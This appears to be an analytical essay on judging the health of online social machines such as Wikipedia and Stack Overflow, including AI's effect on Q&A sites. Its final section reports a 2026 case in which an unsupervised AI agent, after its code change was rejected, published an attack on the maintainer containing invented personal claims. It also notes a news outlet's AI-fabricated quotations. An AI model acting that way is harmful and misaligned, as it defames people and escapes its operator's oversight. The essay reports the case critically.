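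To work out which stage a machine has reached, they examine it along three axes.

| Axis | What to ask | A good sign on the bird site |
|---|---|---|
| Sociality | Are there stories worth telling, within the machine and about it? Do people tell them? | Members discuss the strange call, and a newspaper reports it. |
| Sustainability | Can the machine react to change and renew its material? Can members easily connect their stories with other people's? Do outsiders become members? | When the common birds become boring, the site adds bats. Some of the newspaper's readers join. |
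| Emergence | Do members create the shared stories together? Is authority over those stories spread among them? | Some members start a map of night-time calls that nobody asked for, and the organisers let them run it. |

Each axis depends on the ones before it. A machine can't renew its stories if it never had any, and members can't build something together unless enough of them stay or keep arriving. But problems can also spread from a later axis to an earlier one. If the organisers banned the map, the people who made it might leave, and a problem with emergence would become a problem with sustainability. Tarte and colleagues think a machine must be vigorous on all three axes to thrive, but don't claim this is enough.

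### Zooniverse, Wikipedia and Facebook in 2014

Tarte and colleagues judged Zooniverse, the site for volunteer science, to be thriving. It grew out of Galaxy Zoo, a project started in July 2007 in which 165,000 volunteers sorted images of more than 900,000 galaxies by shape. By early 2014 Zooniverse was running 20 projects, had launched seven in the previous year and had about a million registered participants. Tarte and colleagues counted 250 scholarly articles presenting results from its projects. It also had good stories, such as that of Hanny's Voorwerp, a strange object that a volunteer noticed in one image. The object got its own website and a comic.

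Wikipedia had plenty of stories too, since every article has a history of edits and arguments. Tarte and colleagues thought its trouble was with emergence, because roles that had developed through use had become requirements and a formal bureaucracy left little room for anything new. As evidence of decline, they noted that the number of active administrators, who can block accounts and delete pages, had fallen from about 1,000 in 2007 to 600. Becoming an administrator was so hard that only two people did it in March 2010. They also quoted a magazine article that blamed Wikipedia's "crushing bureaucracy" and abrasive atmosphere for putting off newcomers.

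They contrasted Wikipedia with online "social editions" of historical texts, in which scholars and readers annotate a work together and can keep several versions of it. The comparison is a little unfair, because an encyclopedia has good reasons to settle on one version. Someone looking up the boiling point of ethanol wants one answer. Some of what looks like poor emergence may be unavoidable if a social machine is to do its particular job well.

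Tarte and colleagues weren't sure Facebook was a social machine, and used it partly to test their method. They found many stories there, but nearly all were "just another user's journey". People broadcast their own lives in parallel, and their stories seldom became entangled. Tarte and colleagues therefore diagnosed a lack of reactivity, which belongs to the sustainability axis, and said Facebook was in decline because it was failing to keep people engaged. Their evidence was a press article and some survey data suggesting that users, especially teenagers, were moving to other sites such as Twitter.

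### How the diagnoses turned out

The verdict on Zooniverse held up, at least for a while. *Science Learning via Participation in Online Citizen Science* (2016) reports more than 1.4 million registered users and about 40 active projects, twice as many as two years earlier. The number of projects is better evidence than the number of users, because people rarely delete an account when they lose interest.

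Tarte and colleagues were mostly wrong about Facebook because they took a real change in one group for a change in the whole machine. The company reported 1.23 billion monthly users at the end of 2013 and 3.07 billion at the end of 2023. They were right that American teenagers were losing interest. Surveys by the Pew Research Center found that the share of them using Facebook fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022. But the share using Twitter also fell, from 33% to 23%, so the teenagers were very unlikely to have moved there.

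Tarte and colleagues based their verdict on a failure to keep participants, so Facebook's gain of nearly two billion users has to count against it. This holds even though a machine can gain users while its social life declines, since someone who opens Facebook once a month to sell a bicycle counts as a user.

Facebook also did badly on who has authority, a question Tarte and colleagues didn't discuss in its case. Shadbolt and colleagues describe how, from 2009, Facebook let users vote on changes to its privacy policies if a proposal attracted 7,000 comments. The result was binding only if 30% of all users voted, and turnout never reached 0.5%. In 2012 Facebook asked users whether to abolish the system. About 668,000 people voted, 88% of them to keep it, and Facebook abolished it. The company then kept growing for more than a decade. Either a machine can thrive without sharing authority, or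 growth on that scale isn't thriving. We can't tell which from the three axes, because Tarte and colleagues give no independent sign of thriving to check them against.

Wikipedia's record is mixed. The number of active administrators on the English-language site kept falling, to under 500. But the number of regular editors, which had been falling since 2007, levelled off at about the time of the diagnosis, and the site grew from about 4.4 million articles at the start of 2014 to 7 million in 2025. Fewer administrators may also be enough if bots catch more of the vandalism. Many candidates had been put off by the long public questioning used to choose administrators. In October 2024 the community tried a secret ballot instead and elected 11 at once. Tarte and colleagues had identified a real problem, but they were wrong if they thought the roles had become permanently fixed.

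### How much depends on the observer

Looking for stories has an advantage over looking only at totals because it directs attention to what members do with each other. One site could record a million classifications a month from people who never communicate, while members of another could make a discovery together with far fewer classifications.

But Tarte and colleagues don't say how many stories a healthy machine needs, how often those stories should merge or how many outsiders should join. Suppose 10,000 people read about the bird site and 50 sign up. That might be excellent if the site loses 10 members a month, and alarming if it loses 100. Two careful observers could reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. The 2014 diagnoses relied largely on numbers of users and administrators to show which stage a machine had reached, and used the stories mainly to explain why.

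The verdict also depends on where an observer looks. In 2016, boat owners in Louisiana used a Facebook group to locate people stranded by floods, and coordinated the rescues with other apps. The rescuers' and victims' stories were closely entangled. Smart and colleagues suggest that a particular use of Facebook, such as organising a birthday party, may be a social machine in its own right, with Facebook serving as scaffolding. Luczak-Roesch and Tinati (2017), in *The social in the platform trap*, also argue against a narrow focus on individual systems. If they are right, "Facebook is in decline" was too broad a verdict, because it covered many social machines at once.

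Vass and Munson (2015) raise another objection in *Revisiting the Three Rs of Social Machines*. They apply the story criteria to the ancient Library of Alexandria and find that it fits them very well. The library had compelling characters, its fame attracted scholars, and their work gave later scholars something to build on. They conclude that the approach may struggle to identify what is unique about social machines on the Web.

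This is a good objection to using stories to *define* social machines, but it is weaker against using them to check a machine's health, because a health check is no less useful if it also works on other things. The objection matters more if it means that the criteria overlook causes of decline that the Library never faced. For example, a company can redesign its website overnight and break a habit that millions of people share, and none of the three axes specifically covers that.

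### Writing the biography of a galaxy collection

The same group soon tried to make the method more systematic. In *Archetypal Narratives in Social Machines*, Tarte, Willcox and colleagues (2015) turned to prosopography, which historians use to study many lives together. A historian might ask the same questions about every member of a medieval parliament, such as where they were born and how they died, then look for patterns. Tarte and colleagues proposed studying everything in a social machine this way, including its software and data.

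Their questionnaire looks for five elements in each life story:

- the setting, including routines, conventions and technical limits;
- a change in the protagonist's surroundings;
- a change in the protagonist;
- a change in how the protagonist and its surroundings interact;
- an event, such as a meeting, a beginning or an end.

The researcher also notes how far each element arose by coincidence, how far somebody planned it, how much it led to and how long it lasted.

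One of their protagonists is a collection of images from Galaxy Zoo. In July 2007 a volunteer started a forum thread about a green galaxy. In August another opened a thread called "Give peas a chance!" for pictures of small green objects that looked like peas. Contributors made many pea jokes, named themselves the Peas Corps and argued about which objects belonged. Some wrote programs to search the original astronomical database for more. In July 2008 a student astronomer at Yale started a project with stricter criteria, and in November 2009 a scientific paper announced a new type of galaxy.

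The peas illustrate all three of the 2014 axes. The story was worth telling, it drew in more people and material, and volunteers with no official authority began the work that became a discovery. A count of completed classifications alone would not have shown this.

The biography of the retweet is harder to interpret. In March 2007 a Twitter user asked others to "echo" a message. Somebody else coined "ReTweet" a month later, and "RT" followed in 2008. Twitter introduced a retweet button in November 2009, which some users liked and others resented because they couldn't add a comment. One critic later complained that the button took the "social" out of social media. An observer could see the button as good reactivity, since the company had learned from its users, or as a loss of shared authority, since the company now controlled something they had invented.

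Tarte and colleagues drew up the five elements with a small group of researchers from different fields, then asked members of their own project to try them out. They acknowledge that it is still hard to decide what data would show that an element is present, and how to sample it. The method also describes the life of any machine, even a dying forum, without measuring its health. Researchers could use it to check health by comparing periods. If 20 out of 100 unplanned threads led to a joint project in one year, and only 2 out of 100 did five years later, that would be fairly clear evidence that emergence had declined.

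*Observing Social Machines Part 2* (De Roure, Hooper and colleagues, 2015) treats stories as one instrument in a doctor's bag, alongside activity logs, surveys and experiments. Logs can show who did something but not why, though researchers can usually ask the people concerned. The paper says that no single method gives a complete picture, and warns that there is "rarely or never an omniscient narrator", although many papers are written as if there were. The warning applies to the 2014 paper's account of Facebook, which includes no interviews with Facebook users.

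Murray-Rust, Tarte and colleagues (2015), in *On Wayfaring in Social Machines*, add the question of what a machine is like to inhabit. They distinguish *transport*, in which people want only to reach a destination, from *wayfaring*, in which they find their way by signs and may meet others. Someone who looks up a date on Wikipedia and leaves is using it for transport, while someone who follows a category link, reads the argument on an article's discussion page and joins in is wayfaring. Wayfaring may help explain how readers become members, which the sustainability axis covers but doesn't explain.

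### Sorting machines by their features

Smart and colleagues instead classified social machines by their features. They asked ten computer scientists from their own laboratory to pick three machines at a time, two similar and one different, and to explain the difference. For example, someone might group Facebook with Twitter and set Galaxy Zoo apart because it has far fewer users. This produced 117 distinctions covering 56 machines. Smart and colleagues then merged similar distinctions and consulted earlier research, arriving at 33 dimensions with 106 possible characteristics.

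Fifteen of the dimensions concern participation and interaction, such as whether users are anonymous. Eight concern the goal and the task, four concern quality checks, four concern people's motives and rewards, and two concern the technology. Each machine is supposed to have exactly one characteristic on each dimension. For example, its goal is either visible to participants or hidden from them.

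These categories are much easier to apply consistently than "a story worth telling", and they can reveal combinations that nobody has tried. But they describe a machine's type, which can stay the same while the machine fails. Wikipedia's goal, output and software were much the same in 2014 as in 2007. In a trial with one researcher and a shorter list of features, Galaxy Zoo and another astronomy project, Planet Hunters, were classified identically. Most of those features would still have matched if volunteers had deserted only one of the projects.

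A few dimensions could show a decline, such as the proportion of participants who are active, though the classification records this only as high, low or balanced. Smart and colleagues also suggest using the classification to find which combinations of features go with success. If machines with hidden goals usually lost their volunteers sooner, for example, designers would have a reason to make goals visible. Such findings would complement the stories well, but they require a measure of success, which the classification doesn't supply.

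### Healthy machines that do harm

A social machine can be healthy and still do harm. *A Storm in an IoT Cup* (2018) describes spammers who attacked a website and were themselves coordinated by new social machines, or "perhaps an anti-social machine". If the spammers swapped tricks, recruited newcomers and changed tactics whenever the website blocked them, they would do well on sociality and sustainability.

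The online hunt for the Boston Marathon bombers is a more troubling case. It had a mystery, a villain and a huge audience. New photographs kept arriving, and people who heard about the search could join it in minutes. Strangers built the accusations together, and nobody was in charge. While it lasted, the hunt would have scored well on all three axes, although it was accusing innocent people. The lack of a moderator with the power to withdraw false accusations contributed to the harm, but it would have improved the score, because such a moderator would have made authority less widely shared.

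A machine can also wrong the people who take part in it. In a study of 689,000 Facebook users published in 2014, academics working with the company altered some users' emotions without specific consent. The Atlantic Council's *The rise of social machines* treats this as exploitation, and calls reCAPTCHA "purely exploitative" because its goal has nothing to do with what its users need. An observer using the three axes would give reCAPTCHA a low score because it has no stories, not because it uses people. The British Sociological Association's *Researching Social Machines* warns that when people unwittingly train predictive software through their online choices, the software may then narrow the choices they have. This could happen even while they are telling each other excellent stories.

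The researchers knew that social machines could do harm. According to SOCIAM's *Research Themes*, the project's core objective is to learn to build machines that are "sustainable and effective". A spam network could be both, but the project also includes work on trust, privacy and accountability. De Roure and colleagues complain that researchers tend to study popular, successful machines and neglect those that are malicious or go wrong. They also say that researchers need to consider a machine's purpose.

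It is probably best to judge health and goodness separately. The emergence axis doesn't cover effects on people outside the group, though it can look like a moral test because shared authority is often good for those who share it. To find out whether a machine is harming people, one has to ask who is worse off because of what it does, whether they agreed to it, and whether anyone can put it right. Some of the bureaucracy that Tarte and colleagues saw as a symptom of Wikipedia's decline helps to put harm right, because someone falsely accused of a crime in an article can complain to people who have the authority to remove the accusation.

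## What participation data show about health

Participation data are easier to check than stories about a social machine, because anyone who relies on stories has to decide which ones count. Two observers with the same records should agree on how many people edited Wikipedia last month. They may still disagree about whether that number is a sign of good health, because that depends on what the machine is for and who is judging it.

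### Health for whom

Hooper, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *Social Machines in Practice*, suggest defining a social machine by the problem it solves, though they add that it usually solves different problems for different people. One of their examples is SkillsPlanner, a project to match people's skills with construction work in London. Its owner wants to make money and ease a shortage of skilled builders. Colleges want jobs for their graduates, the local council wants jobs for its residents, and construction companies want subcontractors who can deliver. If the site filled 1,000 jobs in a month but 900 went to people from outside London, the companies might call it a success and the council might not.

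Hooper and colleagues point to a method for dealing with "tussles", the points where the parties' interests clash. It involves working out who has control in each tussle, what harm an imbalance does and how to correct it. Hooper and colleagues also list conditions that help a social machine succeed, including trust, members with something in common, and rules that can change as the community grows. The list comes from their own experience of building these systems, so it doesn't show how much each condition matters.

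Growth is an obvious sign of success for a social network that sells advertising, but some social machines are meant to stay small. Hooper and colleagues describe Uncommon, a members' site that closed one day a week and limited people's visits to keep it small and good. A fall in daily use there might have meant that the design was working. Hanschke, Manataki and colleagues, in *Designing a Social Machine for the Heart Manual Service*, called their prototype for staff who support heart patients "a great success" after seven testers gave it an average of 86.4 out of 100 for usability. That score is good evidence that staff could use the site, but little evidence of whether they would come back.

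### What the usual measures miss

The most common measure is the number of active contributors, but it can be slow to reveal a problem. Suppose a gardening forum has 1,000 active members. Each month 5% of members leave and a quarter of the 200 newcomers stay, so the forum loses 50 people and gains 50. Then the regulars become short-tempered, and only a tenth of newcomers stay. A month later the forum has 970 members, and hardly anyone notices. After a year it has about 724, and it will go on shrinking towards 400.

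The share of newcomers who stay would have shown this much sooner, but that figure can mislead too. If the forum becomes so unfriendly that only 20 determined people join each month and half of them stay, the share looks excellent even though the forum gains only 10 members a month.

Counting contributions can hide the work they create. If ten volunteers maintain a piece of software and the number of proposed changes rises from 100 a week to 400, the project appears to be thriving, even though the volunteers may be close to quitting. Tsvetkova and colleagues note that bots can help a community by handling large volumes of work, but can also create new kinds of work for people. A light workload isn't necessarily a good sign either, since people may have abandoned the project.

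On a help site, one can measure how long people wait for a useful answer. Suppose volunteers take an hour to answer an easy question and ten hours to answer a hard one. With 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones, the average wait is 1.9 hours. If people take 80 of the easy questions to a chatbot instead, the site's average rises to 5.5 hours, although no volunteer has become slower.

Researchers can also measure how concentrated authority is, for example by the share of all blocks that the ten busiest administrators impose. A high share shows that the site depends on a few people, but not whether anyone can overrule them. It is also unclear how much concentration harms a machine. Hooper and colleagues think closely controlled systems are unlikely to keep growing, but Facebook grew for another decade after it abolished its users' votes on policy.

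### Measuring a conversation

None of these figures shows whether people listen to each other. Roy, Yi and Stevens (2018), in *Measuring The Health of Our Public Conversations*, proposed four indicators that would. They were writing for Cortico, a nonprofit that built on research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Laboratory for Social Machines. The indicators are:

- **shared attention**, or whether people are talking about the same things;
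- **shared reality**, or whether they are using the same facts;
- **variety**, or whether they meet different opinions grounded in those facts;
- **receptivity**, or whether they are open, civil and willing to listen.

Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, took up the idea. According to the blogger musically-ut (2019), Dorsey described shared attention and shared reality as percentages of a conversation, and receptivity in terms of how toxic the conversation was and how likely people were to leave it.

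An unhealthy conversation could score well on several of these measures. During the hunt for the Boston Marathon bombers, thousands of people paid attention to the same photographs, and those who agreed on a false suspect were using the same "facts". A measure of shared reality would therefore need a way to decide which facts are true. Toxicity is also hard to measure, because people with a real grievance are often rude. Twitter later chose a team led from Leiden University to work on the problem. The team planned to separate incivility, which can serve a purpose in political argument, from intolerance such as racism.

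Twitter's plan began in March 2018, when Dorsey promised a "rigorous and independently vetted set of metrics" with public results (The Next Web). Fortune (2018) reported that he admitted not knowing whether Cortico's metrics were the best. That July, Twitter announced it had chosen two teams from more than 230 proposals. The Leiden team would study echo chambers and uncivil discussion, and the other, led from Oxford, would study whether contact between different groups reduced prejudice.

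Neither team got the data it needed. Columbia Journalism Review's *Silicon Valley's Stonewalling* (2019) reports that the Oxford team had left by March 2019 because it couldn't agree with Twitter on how to receive the data, and that the Leiden team still had no data that December. Bocconi University's *Devising Metrics for Assessing Echo Chambers, Incivility, and Intolerance on Twitter* lists the Leiden project as running until 2021, with four planned metrics of its own. Twitter also hired its own health researchers from 2019, but Platformer's *How a Twitter plan to counter extremism fell apart* reports that the team had shrunk from 15 people to two by 2022, in the turmoil around Elon Musk's purchase of the company. In May 2023, Cortico added a note to its original post saying it had never worked on the metrics because it had decided to build alternatives to social media instead.

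The four indicators therefore never had the public test that Dorsey promised. They may be good, but researchers could not test them without data that only Twitter could provide. Researchers know much more about Wikipedia and the programming site Stack Overflow than about Twitter, largely because both publish records of what their contributors do.

### Why Wikipedia's newcomers stopped staying

The number of people making at least five edits a month on the English-language Wikipedia passed 50,000 in 2007, then fell by more than a third over about six years. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), Aaron Halfaker and colleagues asked whether Wikipedia was attracting worse newcomers or treating good ones worse. They had people judge from samples of newcomers' first edits whether each newcomer meant well.

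The share of newcomers who meant well had changed little since 2006, but the community had become more likely to reject their edits, and newcomers whose early edits were rejected were less likely to stay. Halfaker and colleagues traced part of this to software that helps editors find and undo vandalism quickly. The software protected articles but also made it easy to reject a clumsy, well-meant edit without explanation. They also found that Wikipedia's formal rules had become harder to change, especially for newer editors, which is much the same problem that Tarte and colleagues saw in the site's bureaucracy.

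Edits in the study weren't rejected at random, so some of the newcomers who left might have left anyway. Judging the quality of their edits reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. In 2018 Nathan TeBlunthuis, Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill looked for the same pattern in hundreds of wikis on Wikia, a site that mostly hosted fan communities. They could test only some of the original findings, but those held up. Newcomers whose work was rejected tended to leave, and rules tended to become harder to change as wikis aged. So growing communities probably fall into this pattern without anyone intending it, and Wikipedia's software probably made it worse rather than creating it.

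Since the decline levelled off, the monthly number of editors has mostly stayed between 30,000 and 45,000. The newer worry is about readers. PPC Land (2026) reports that human traffic to Wikipedia fell by 8% in a year while total visits rose, because visits by programs that collect web pages automatically more than made up for the loss. Total visits alone would have made it look as if Wikipedia was becoming more popular. Most editors start as readers, so a loss of readers could lead to a loss of editors some years later, as in the gardening forum.

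### How researchers isolated the effect of ChatGPT

On Stack Overflow, programmers post questions, other programmers answer them, and users vote on both. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within six months, weekly posts on the site fell from about 60,000 to 40,000. But they had already been falling by roughly 7,000 a year since 2016, so the timing alone doesn't prove that ChatGPT was responsible.

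del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were programming sites for Russian and Chinese speakers, most of whom had no official access to ChatGPT. The other two were about mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT then did badly.

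The method, called difference-in-differences, uses the other sites to estimate what would have happened to Stack Overflow without ChatGPT. If Stack Overflow fell from 100 posts to 70 while the other sites fell from 100 to 90, the estimated effect would be a fall from 90 to 70, or 22%. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did this for every week from January 2022 to May 2023 with the equation

log(posts) = site effect + week effect + *β* × (1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT, otherwise 0).

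The site effect allows for some sites being busier than others, and the week effect allows for anything that affected all of them at once, such as Christmas. The estimate of *β* is −0.163, which means that posts fell by 1 − e^(−0.163), or about 15%, on average over the six months. The estimated weekly fall grew as more people took up ChatGPT, and settled at about 25% by the end of April 2023. For questions alone, the average fall was only about 10%, and the statistical evidence was weaker.

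The estimate assumes that, without ChatGPT, Stack Overflow would have moved in step with the other sites. It had done so before ChatGPT, and the result held when del Rio-Chanona and colleagues allowed each site its own long-term trend. Some people in Russia and China got around the restrictions and used ChatGPT, which would make the estimate too small.

A more serious concern is that the decline could have come from something else that affected mainly English-speaking programmers at the same time, such as the layoffs at technology companies that winter. Two further findings make ChatGPT the better explanation. Posts fell more for widely used programming languages, for which ChatGPT had more training data. And in a survey of developers, those who used ChatGPT were 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute to Stack Overflow every week than similar developers who didn't. That difference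 is small, but the survey probably missed people who had already left the site.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that posts fell by roughly 20% within 15 weeks, and Burtch and colleagues also found a fall in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024). These studies are good evidence that ChatGPT caused much of the early drop.

### Under a thousand questions a month

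The fall since then has been far larger. PPC Land gives the following counts from Stack Overflow's public database.

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016, the busiest year | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

Stack Overflow received 969 questions in September 2026, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), down from about 207,000 in March 2014. The recent monthly figures are approximate. For December 2025, KIberblick reports 4,166 questions and PPC Land reports 3,314. The database excludes deleted questions, and more have been deleted from older months, so the true fall is probably a little steeper. The figures don't measure how many people still read the old answers.

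Nobody can repeat the 2024 comparison for these years, because AI models are now good at mathematics and available in Russia and China, so the other sites no longer show what would have happened without AI. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, warns against blaming AI for the whole decline, since the site was already shrinking and its moderators went on strike in 2023 over its policy on AI-written posts. The strike began after the 2024 study's data ended, so it can't explain the 25% fall, but it may have contributed to the later decline.

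Stack Overflow also had a reputation for treating beginners harshly. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, ignored or downvoted without explanation. People put up with this while there was nowhere better to ask. Harsh treatment and AI are therefore largely compatible explanations, because a chatbot is most attractive to someone who expects strangers to be rude.

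Studies disagree about who left. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that in the first six months, posts by first-time users fell by only about 8% relative to the comparison sites, while posts by people with between 1 and 100 earlier posts fell by more than a fifth. Burtch and colleagues, however, found a sharp fall among new users. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with the highest reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes research by Junlei Du and colleagues on seven sites in Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. They found that where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell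 by close to half, but committed regulars barely changed.

Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. The number of first-time posters can hold steady while fewer of them stay. Different sites may also lose different kinds of people first.

### A sick community or a met need

In October 2026 Stack Overflow's head of community replied that those reporting the site's death had confused "a change in how people access knowledge" with the disappearance of the knowledge (quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026). This argument has some merit. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed developers who use AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. Someone who gets a correct answer in seconds is better off than someone who waits for a stranger to reply, and it would be odd to treat that as a sign of poor health.

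The kinds of question that declined support this view. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had an AI model sort 54,600 Python programming questions by difficulty, after checking it against human judgements. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to about 7% three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The loss of easy questions was concentrated in common topics, which AI models handle best.

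People seem to be posting fewer hard questions, even though Han and colleagues describe complex knowledge as persisting. Advanced questions became a larger share of the total, but Han and colleagues estimate that the total across 30 programming languages was about 80% below the earlier trend by the end of the three years. As a rough calculation, if 100 questions became 20, the basic ones would fall from 33 to about 1 and the advanced ones from 15 to about 11. We can't tell from a count of questions whether people are getting good answers to the hard ones from AI as well, or have given up because the experts have gone.

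Researchers could test whether Stack Overflow is still useful by collecting 200 hard problems from working programmers and giving them to current AI models. If the models solved 190, the researchers could post the other ten on the site and see whether anyone solved them. Quick, correct replies to all ten would mean that the site was small but still useful. A thousand questions a month may be healthy for a community with enough people to answer them.

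Even if AI meets everyone's needs today, the community had uses that you can't see from its members' individual questions. Unlike an answer in a private chat, a public answer helps everyone who finds it later, and other people can correct it. SmarterArticles points out that many people joined by asking a basic question, and those who got help might later return to help others. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also feared that AI companies would run short of human writing to train on. That looks less urgent than it did in 2024, because AI models have so far kept getting better at programming while the supply of new questions has collapsed. But they may still struggle with new tools that nobody has discussed in public.

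Most of the need seems to have been met elsewhere, but the community is in steep decline. Han and colleagues note that Reddit, where people go more for conversation, saw no comparable fall. This suggests that a social machine is most exposed to AI when people come to it only for answers. Wikipedia's readers mostly come just for answers too, but its editors also come to build something together, which may protect it for longer.

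### Rules for contributions from AI

Communities that still receive plenty of contributions have trouble checking them, because AI can produce an article or a code change in a minute and a volunteer may need an hour to review it. Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT within a week of its release. In August 2025 the English-language Wikipedia let administrators delete an article without the usual week of discussion if it showed clear signs that nobody had reviewed the AI's text, such as references to works that don't exist. That November its editors adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch.

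Open-source software projects, which publish their code and often accept changes from strangers, have responded differently to AI-written contributions. Since 2025, the QEMU project, which makes a program that imitates computer hardware, has refused code it believes came from AI, partly because of doubts about who owns the copyright. Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, allows AI help if contributors take responsibility for the result and disclose substantial use. The charting library matplotlib requires a human who understands the change. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, announced that the project would stop paying for reports of security flaws, after people had flooded it with worthless AI-written reports.

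Fedora's approach seems the most sensible for a project that can enforce it, because a good change is useful whoever or whatever wrote it, and somebody has to answer questions about it. But it depends on people being honest, and the agents that tried to edit Wikipedia in 2026 disclosed nothing. A ban also depends on honesty, and it turns away careful contributors who admit to using AI.

Any of these rules could repeat the mistake Halfaker and colleagues found on Wikipedia. A newcomer who writes poor English may use a chatbot to tidy an accurate paragraph, and if an editor quickly deletes it, the project may lose someone who would have stayed for years. Projects could watch for this by recording how many hours reviewers spend on each change they accept and how many honest newcomers return after a rejection. A rule that halves the reviewers' hours but also halves the number of newcomers who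 return might lead to a shortage of reviewers later.

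## An AI agent attacks a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent submitted a change to the charting library matplotlib, breaking the project's rule that a human must understand the submitted code. After a volunteer rejected the change, the agent published an attack on the volunteer. The case is unusually well documented because the volunteer investigated it in public and the person who ran the agent later gave an account.

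### From a rejected change to an apology

People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Scott Shambaugh writes that matplotlib's volunteers were struggling to review a surge of poor contributions written with AI, so they required any new code to involve a human who could show that they understood it.

The agent called itself MJ Rathbun. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an AI agent a personality and leave it to work unattended. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the agent was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue", which described a possible small gain in speed. Shambaugh closed the request, which he regarded as routine.

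The agent replied with a link to a post of about 1,100 words on its blog, in which it accused Shambaugh of prejudice and claimed that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting his "little fiefdom". It had searched his earlier contributions for signs of hypocrisy and searched the web for personal information about him, and it presented some invented details as facts. In a second post, it listed lessons from the dispute, including "Fight back". The agent then apologised in the code discussion and in another post, but the first post stayed online and the agent kept submitting changes to other projects.

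The news site Ars Technica then covered the story in an article that included quotations Shambaugh had never written. Shambaugh guessed that someone had asked a chatbot to collect quotations from his blog, which blocks AI programs, and that the chatbot had made them up. Ars Technica took the article down and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

### The operator's account

The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports. They wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They gave it its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and switched between AI models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

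The operator's account, which Shambaugh reproduces, describes very little supervision. They told the agent to schedule its own work and to blog about it, so they could read the blog instead of getting messages. When it told them someone had commented on its code, they usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me". They say they didn't order the attack or read it before it went up. When the agent reported the angry reaction, they wrote, "you should act more professional." They kept it running for six days after the attack and haven't explained why.

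They also published SOUL.md, the OpenClaw file that set the agent's personality. It begins by describing the agent as a "scientific programming God". According to the file, the agent should have strong opinions, swear when that suits the moment, defend free speech, and try to work things out before asking for help. If it is right, it shouldn't back down or let humans or other AI systems bully it. Because the agent remembers nothing between sessions, it should also use its files as memory and update SOUL.md as it learns who it is.

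Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safety training, and no instruction to be cruel. Its "Only Real Rule" is not to be an asshole and not to leak private information. Some lines encouraged the attack and at least one forbade it, so the agent wasn't simply following its file.

It is also unclear who wrote those lines. Mistakes such as "Your a scientific programming God!" suggest that a person wrote some of them, while others read like AI writing. The agent could edit the file, and the operator says they don't know when "Don't stand down" appeared.

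### Whether the agent acted alone

Shambaugh considered three explanations and gave odds for each.

| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval | 75% | The code change, attack and apology came within 59 hours of continuous activity. Long, researched posts followed one another too fast for a person. |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could have sent messages throughout, and waited six days to come forward. |
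| A human posed as an AI agent | 5% | Nobody had seen an attack like this before. One study estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on the agents' site Moltbook. |

The 59 hours are strong evidence that no human did everything by hand, since hardly anyone could keep going that long. They are much weaker evidence that no operator ordered the post, because someone could have typed "write a post about this guy", gone to bed, and left the same record of activity.

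As a rough calculation, suppose we start from the Moltbook estimate and assume a 54% chance that a person was behind the attack, or odds of about 1.2 to 1. Shambaugh gives a combined 25% to the two explanations that involve a person, or odds of 1 to 3. To justify that shift, the evidence has to be about 3.5 times as likely if the agent acted alone as if a person was behind the attack. That is a modest requirement, but most of the evidence counts only against the explanation that a human did everything by hand.

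Judging whether the operator gave the order therefore depends largely on whether one believes them. In their favour, the agent apologised and made no further attacks, which would be odd if the aim was to cause trouble, and the operator admitted to many things that make them look bad. But no outsider has seen the agent's full logs. Shambaugh's odds seem reasonable, though 20% could easily be too low.

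### Who was to blame

Under each of these explanations, some person did something wrong. An operator who ordered the attack is as responsible for it as if they had written it. If the agent acted alone, the operator is responsible for letting it publish anything about real people, telling it not to ask, and leaving it running after it had done harm.

There is little sign of a responsibility gap here. The operator could have predicted that an agent with strong opinions, its own blog and no one checking its posts would eventually publish something unfair about somebody, even if they probably couldn't have predicted an attack on Shambaugh in particular. Their best excuse is that the agent may have made its own personality more combative, but that excuse is weaker because they weren't reading the personality file.

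Finding the operator was the harder problem. Shambaugh points out that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it in theory, but that nobody can find out whose computer it is running on. He asked the operator to get in touch, said he wasn't upset, and said they could stay anonymous. He wanted to know which model and personality file they had used, and was willing to give up holding a named person to account to learn what had gone wrong.

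He didn't treat the agent as an ordinary wrongdoer either. He says he wrote his reply to it mostly for future agents that might read the page, to teach them how to behave. That purpose is closer to training than to moral address, although the reply resembles moral address because he was answering the agent that had insulted him.

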